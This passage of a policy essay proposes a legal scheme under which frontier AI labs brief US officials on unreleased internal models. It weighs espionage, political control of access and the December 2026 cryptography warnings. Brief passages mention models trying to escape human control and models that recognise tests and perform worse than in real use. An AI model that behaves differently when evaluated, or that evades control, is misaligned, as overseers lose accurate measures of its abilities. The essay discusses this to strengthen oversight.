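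Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a different worry, that auditors have little to verify. Labs rarely make precise safety claims that a test could prove wrong, and no one has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. But a good briefing would consist largely of simpler claims. An evaluator can check whether a model exists, when staff began using it and how it scored on a particular test, even if nobody can say how dangerous it is.

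### A design that combines the proposals

The following design combines the best parts of these proposals and specifies who would receive the briefings. It would need a law, which should cover any company whose training computation exceeds a threshold, whatever its revenue. Otherwise, like California's rule on internal models, it would probably not cover Safe Superintelligence.

**Trigger.** A lab tests each model before its first internal use, and every 30 days while staff keep changing it. The lab must notify the government within 72 hours if the model can handle tasks 50% longer than any model in its last report or notice could. It must also do so if the model succeeds at a kind of cyberattack that no reported model could manage, or starts doing a new kind of work, such as designing training runs.

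At the pace METR measured in November, task length doubles every 3.6 months, so it grows by 50% in about two months (3.6 × log₂ 1.5 ≈ 2.1). In ordinary times, each lab would therefore send roughly one notice between quarterly reports. An agency could handle that many notices from half a dozen labs.

**Regular report.** Every 90 days the lab sends a short report, even if nothing has triggered a notice. It contains:

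- every internal model stronger than the lab's best public one, with the dates when training ended and internal use began
- what each model can do, with its success rates and the conditions of the tests
- what the lab uses it for, and how much of its research AI now leads
- who outside the company has access, including foreign organisations
- any theft, escape or serious loss of control
- what the lab expects to finish training in the next six months
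- abilities that staff have noticed but not yet tested

The directors of CAISI and the NSA would receive the full report. The national security adviser would receive a one-page summary that must include the success rates and test conditions. The adviser would tell the president about any triggered notice within a week. All three would sign for what they receive, so that there is no later doubt about whether the White House knew. The proposal would also need to limit what they may do with the information.

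**Independent check.** Before staff use any new version of a model, the lab sends an outside auditor that version's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights. Changing even one weight produces a different hash. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), proposes this method to enforce a waiting period. Here, CAISI could choose a version at random months later, ask for its weights and use the hash to confirm that it was testing the same model the lab had used.

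CAISI would run these tests itself. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier labs, having the government assess them could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. An embedded evaluator would check that the list of models was complete.

**Duty to correct.** If the lab, CAISI or the evaluator discovers that a report was wrong, the lab has 72 hours to correct it, and the correction goes to everyone who received the report. The lab is not fined for an honest mistake that it corrects, but it is fined heavily if it knew about a mistake and kept quiet.

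### If the model improves between reports

Suppose that on 1 March a lab reports a model that completes 20-hour tasks half the time. On 5 April a retrained version manages 26-hour tasks, which is 1.3 times the reported figure, so the lab doesn't have to notify the government. On 25 April engineers connect the model to better tools and the figure rises to 31 hours, 1.55 times the reported figure, so the lab must notify the government by 28 April.

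With quarterly reports alone, officials would have heard nothing until 30 May. The trigger saves them about a month, and the president could know by 5 May. CAISI might need another week or two to repeat the tests. Waiting for that would use up much of the time saved, so the president's page should include the result and mark it as unconfirmed until then.

Comparing each version with the last report or notice closes the loophole that Kwon and Casper found in laws that assess a system at fixed points. If the lab compared each version only with the one before, it would see a rise of 30% followed by one of 19%, and would never have to send a notice. Steps of that size could add up to a very large increase without breaking the rule.

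The design can still miss things. If engineers make a big change the day after a monthly test, the lab may not measure the effect for another 29 days. The lab also may not think to test for the ability that turns out to matter. The last item in the regular report, on abilities that staff have noticed informally, is meant to cover these gaps, but it depends on the engineers talking to whoever writes the report.

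### If the lab understates its results

A lab can easily make its model look weaker by testing it with poor tools and little time, then reporting the low score accurately. The rule that every result must include its test conditions makes this visible, and CAISI can repeat the test with better tools.

Proving that a lab cheated is harder. Suppose a lab reports that its model took over a test system in 3 of 20 attempts, and CAISI's team gets 6 of 20 under the same conditions. Two honest teams testing the same model would differ by at least this much about a third of the time. If the results were 30 and 60 out of 200, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. CAISI therefore needs the budget for hundreds of attempts. The law should also punish a lab more readily for hiding its records or changing the test conditions, which an auditor can prove, than for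 reporting a low score.

How well the threat of punishment works depends on how often CAISI catches understated reports. Suppose it has a 20% chance of catching one each quarter. A lab that understates every report then has a 41% chance of going undetected for a year (0.8⁴), and only a fine of more than five times its quarterly gain would deter a purely calculating company. If an embedded evaluator with access to the raw test results raised the chance of detection to 60%, the lab would have less than a 3% chance of going undetected for a year, and a fine of less than twice the gain would be enough. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that better access would do more than a bigger fine. California's maximum penalty under SB 53, $1 million per violation, would do little to deter a company protecting a lead worth billions.

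The most serious kind of understatement is to leave a model off the list. Hashes don't help, because the lab would never file one for that model. An evaluator could compare the list with records of how the lab used its chips, since a large hidden training run would use far more computing power than the listed models needed. Labs may resist this, and it isn't encouraging that the check on computing power disappeared from METR's study. A protected channel for whistleblowers, which Stix and colleagues also recommend, would give engineers who worked on a hidden model a way to report it.

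Sometimes the lab itself will be fooled. Pistillo and colleagues note that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. If a model performs worse in a test than in real use, an honest lab will report too low a figure, and CAISI may get the same wrong answer. Nobody would notice the error until the model did something in real use that it had failed to do in the test.

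The duty to correct matters most in that situation. Suppose the president has used the report to assure Beijing that no American model can break into a certain kind of military network, and a month later the lab's engineers see one do it. If the correction reaches the White House within days, the president can withdraw the assurance before China discovers it was false.

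## Could telling governments more make matters worse?

Briefing a government on an unreleased model can do harm. A foreign spy might steal the information. Officials might use it to decide who gets the model or what the lab may study. A leader who learned of a sudden advantage might use it recklessly.

### What a spy could steal

Spies have already broken into the kinds of offices that would hold these reports. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had copied background-check records on 21.5 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the emails of the commerce secretary, whose department now houses CAISI. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the NSA's hacking tools in 2016 and 2017, and other attackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.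 In October 2026 the NSA and the FBI warned that hackers linked to the Chinese government were after sensitive data (NSA, 2026).

But spies can also steal a lab's secrets from the lab itself. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of internal models, lists several lapses. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. The March leak about the model came from a misconfigured publishing system. The essay puts the labs' security at roughly level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a nation-state.

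How much danger a government copy adds depends on how secure the lab is. Suppose a foreign service has a 30% chance of stealing a particular fact from the lab within a year, and an independent 10% chance of stealing it from the government. The government's copy then raises the service's chance of getting the fact from 30% to 37% (1 − 0.7 × 0.9). If the lab improves its security until its own risk is 5%, the government's copy raises the total from 5% to 14.5%, almost three times as much. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that the objection is fairly weak today and will get stronger if labs become harder to steal from.

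A report without weights or methods is also much less useful to a thief. Nobody can run a model using only the information that it took over a test system in 3 of 20 attempts, and such results go out of date within months.

A thief could still use such a summary to choose which lab to break into. Its most dangerous part might be the list of outsiders with access, since the intruders who reached Mythos Preview came in through a contractor. Officials could keep that list in a separate file for the people who protect the labs from spies. CAISI could check a lab's results by running the tests on the lab's own computers, so the weights would not have to move.

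Sometimes the secret is just that something is possible. If a rival's mathematicians learned that a particular encryption method had a flaw, they would know where to start looking for it. The president would need to know how urgently to replace the method, but not how the flaw works, and perhaps not even which method has it.

### Who decides which companies get early access?

Under the June 2026 executive order, a lab and the government were supposed to choose a covered model's trusted partners together. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed an account from two people who spoke to CNBC that the White House was dictating the choice by mid-July. Under a federal scheme called Gold Eagle, companies now needed government approval to join Project Glasswing or Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. The White House called participation voluntary,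 but CNBC's sources disputed this.

It was also hard to find out how to get on the list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", and reported that people outside the administration knew little about it. A place on the list is valuable because a bank, for example, that gets a new hacking model a month early can find and repair its own security flaws while its competitors wait.

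The administration has serious reasons for wanting a say. It believed that Anthropic had already given Mythos to an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. It also wanted American systems secured before foreign partners got new models, and gave this as its reason for the request about British testers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as saying in December that cooperation between the labs and the government was "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". It is also fair to ask why a private company should decide which hospitals get protection first.

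The objection is that officials could use the same power to reward friends and punish critics. While the administration was deciding who could use Anthropic's models, the company was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. There is no public evidence that officials chose partners for political reasons, but outsiders can't check because they don't know the criteria.

Government control may also go beyond choosing partners. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. VandeHei compared this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approved of the cooperation behind it. If the report is right, the government has in practice been blocking models under an order that rules out mandatory licensing.

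Earlier briefings could make this worse. When officials restrict a model that is already on sale, its customers notice and complain. Few people would notice if officials stopped a model that only the lab and the NSA knew about. But leaving officials uninformed doesn't reliably keep them out. The White House was angry to discover Anthropic's foreign customer around the start of June, and by July it was reportedly approving the partner lists. The surprise may not have caused the takeover, but if Anthropic had reported the customer at the start, officials would have had one less reason to take control.

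A law on briefings could require officials to give written reasons when they refuse a partner or delay a model, to decide by a deadline, and to publish the number of refusals each year. It could also assign decisions about access to people who don't receive the briefings. That would be difficult if, as VandeHei argues, the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the best models in tests. CAISI does some of this work, so the government could build up a second team, but not quickly.

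Officials could also profit from what they learn. News about unreleased models can move prices a long way, as happened in the first week of December 2026. The STOCK Act of 2012 already bars federal officials from trading on confidential information they get through their jobs.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a practical way to recover the primes from a large enough product. A weakness in the mathematics means the hard direction is easier than people thought. A powerful quantum computer could also solve some of these problems, so governments had already begun moving to "post-quantum" methods, which rely on different mathematics.

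At first Anthropic published what its models found. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described two attacks that researchers had discovered using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. The next day, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at finding such weaknesses, because people were still deciding which new methods to trust.

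VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI, in conversations going back to the summer, that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

According to VandeHei, the administration asked the labs to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The New York Times had reported on 3 December that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop, and to leave any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays that account and puts the request some weeks earlier. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA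 says it isn't slowing AI*).

The public learned about this over one confusing week. On Monday 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum encryption. Independent cryptographers said it wasn't practical. On Wednesday the NSA (2026) told the owners of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods, citing separate discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. It said these discoveries, combined with the danger from quantum computers, posed "a significant threat". The same day the NSA and two other government offices said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

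Neither the government nor the labs said which encryption methods had the flaws. Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the experts who knew were, as he understood it, "sworn to secrecy" and that everyone else had to work from "breadcrumbs". NIST, which sets the civilian standards, posted one short statement late on Thursday that named no algorithm.

OpenAI and Anthropic replied on Saturday 5 December in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website. They said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had "promptly reported" them to the government. They said the weaknesses didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and weren't an immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding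 safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

OpenAI and Anthropic announced no pause. They pointed out that American labs "are not the only research labs". In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) interpreted this as resistance to calls for restricting their research.

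### Was there a good case for a pause?

The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about publishing discoveries, but not slowing down discovery itself. If a flaw threatens systems in use, the people who run them need time to fix it. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would mean less reason for trust. Goldwasser also doubts that anyone can confine mathematics to one country or a few labs. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

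The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption sooner. A mathematical method is much easier to steal than a model, because it might fit on a few pages and a thief doesn't need a data centre to use it. If level 3 fairly describes the labs' security, this fear is reasonable. The NSA also has a more self-interested reason to want such findings kept quiet, since part of its job is to break other countries' codes.

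A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca helps to compare these arguments. A message is already at risk if the years it must stay secret, plus the years it will take to replace the old encryption, exceed the years until someone can break that encryption. A diplomatic cable that must stay secret for ten years, on a network that takes two years to upgrade, needs encryption that will last twelve. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can break the encryption.

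A pause in American research delays a rival in breaking the encryption only if the rival would otherwise have stolen or copied the American work, so it does not slow a Chinese lab that is finding the same flaws by itself. A pause also means that defenders learn less about how urgently they need to upgrade. OpenAI and Anthropic previously expected to take several years to replace their own encryption, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

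A pause limited to research on attacking the old encryption methods would be easier to justify. Defenders already know they should abandon those methods, so a more powerful attack would mainly help thieves. But finding a flaw in the new methods now could keep the world from moving to encryption that also fails. If the NSA asked the labs to stop both kinds of research, it asked for too much.

The episode somewhat supports the worry that reporting a discovery invites pressure to stop the research. A lab that expects such pressure might delay telling officials about its next discovery. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the labs apparently kept working with the government, and the NSA couldn't have issued its warning without their reports. But neither company had a clear legal duty to report, so the next company could decide not to.

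### Would a better-informed leader act more rashly?

Knowledge of a new weapon can make a leader bolder. Harry Truman was meeting Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam in July 1945 when he received a full report on the first atomic test. The next day, according to Henry Stimson's diary, Churchill said the report had made Truman "a changed man" who bossed the whole meeting. Historians still argue about how much this affected the outcome.

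For the next four years the United States was the only country with the bomb. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union, or at least threaten it with attack, before it could build its own. Truman never ordered such an attack, although he knew about the advantage and that it wouldn't last.

A lead in AI might last only months, which could make a president feel more pressure to use it. A president told about a new model immediately has more of that lead left than one told months later. The president could use the extra time to make threats or race further ahead, but advisers would also have longer to test the model and talk the president out of a bad idea. Not knowing about a model prevents rash action only if the president never finds out, and a president who finds out late has to decide in a hurry.

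Acting on a wrong test result may be a more common danger. Suppose that 5% of new models have a dangerous ability, and that a quick test detects it in 90% of those models but also gives a false alarm for 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, the test would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95, so only about a third of the alarms would be real. If a second, independent test with the same accuracy also came out positive, the chance that the ability was real would rise to about 81%.

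A lab that reports early test results promptly will send the White House many false alarms. Waiting for a second test to confirm a result would delay the warning, but a leader who hears too many false alarms might start to ignore them. The lab could instead report the result immediately and include how often similar early results have held up. A sentence such as "About one in three of these turns out to be real" is short enough for a president to remember. A second test is much less useful if it shares the first one's faults, so a different team should design it.

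The closest recent example of overreaction is the week of the encryption warnings, but it came mostly from investors and the public. Caputo and colleagues report that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. By Saturday a US official was reassuring people: "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food." Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts had found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

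Well-informed officials helped cause that alarm by issuing a warning and a reassurance on the same day without enough detail for anyone to reconcile them. Johnson notes that, without that detail, people speculated in increasingly dire terms. VandeHei adds that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected. A confidential briefing should probably come with a draft of what officials would say if the news got out.

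As far as the public record shows, neither this episode nor the alarm over Mythos in April led to a threat against another country. Two episodes aren't enough to establish how a president would behave in a real confrontation, and in both, officials were more worried about American systems than tempted to use the new ability to attack someone else's.

### What if only the company knows?

Keeping the government ignorant leaves the knowledge with an unelected company. Stix and colleagues treat this as one of the two main dangers of using very advanced models in secret, alongside losing control of the models. They think a company that quickly and secretly used its AI to build better AI could gain enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly, before any government was ready to respond.

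No AI company has used a model to challenge a state, and doing so would take much more than a strong model. But the cryptography findings make the possibility less abstract. For a time, a few employees at two companies knew about flaws in the encryption that protects the internet, and their government did not. The companies say they reported the flaws promptly. A less responsible company could instead have kept developing an attack until it could read the messages of its competitors or regulators.

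Telling the president only partly solves this problem. If only the president and one or two chief executives knew about a model, the president could use it against political opponents at home without Congress knowing it existed. Stix and colleagues similarly acknowledge that many of their concerns would remain if the labs merged with a future government project.

The obvious protection is to tell people in more than one branch of government. Every extra reader is another target for spies, but the risk is manageable if the list stays short. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance per year of losing the report to a spy. With three readers, such as the directors of CAISI and the NSA and the national security adviser, the chance of at least one loss is about 3%. Adding the senior member from each party on the House and Senate intelligence committees makes seven readers and raises the chance to about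 7%. The added risk seems worth taking to make it much harder for a president to use a secret model without Congress finding out. Sending the report to 300 officials would raise the chance of a loss to about 95%.

### Which objections can better rules meet?

Any disclosure carries some risks. Once officials know that something is possible, spies can learn it from the government as well as from the lab. A president also can't forget a briefing. A legal limit on how officials may use a lab's report would restrain a department much better than it would restrain the president, who commands the military and can usually find another justification for acting. Someone who thinks a particular president is likely to start a war over a temporary lead therefore has reason to want that president told less. But withholding the information helps only while the lab can keep it from everyone else who might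 tell the White House.

The other objections are mostly about bad or missing rules. Officials don't need weights or methods to understand what a model can do. They can judge a partner without keeping the criteria secret, and ask a lab to guard a discovery without asking it to stop looking for others. A lab could also show a clear rule to its lawyers before deciding what to say.

Labs already tell the government about some of their unreleased models in private conversations, with few public rules about who may receive the information or how they may use it. Without a formal system, those conversations would continue, and most of the dangers that worry critics of disclosure would remain.
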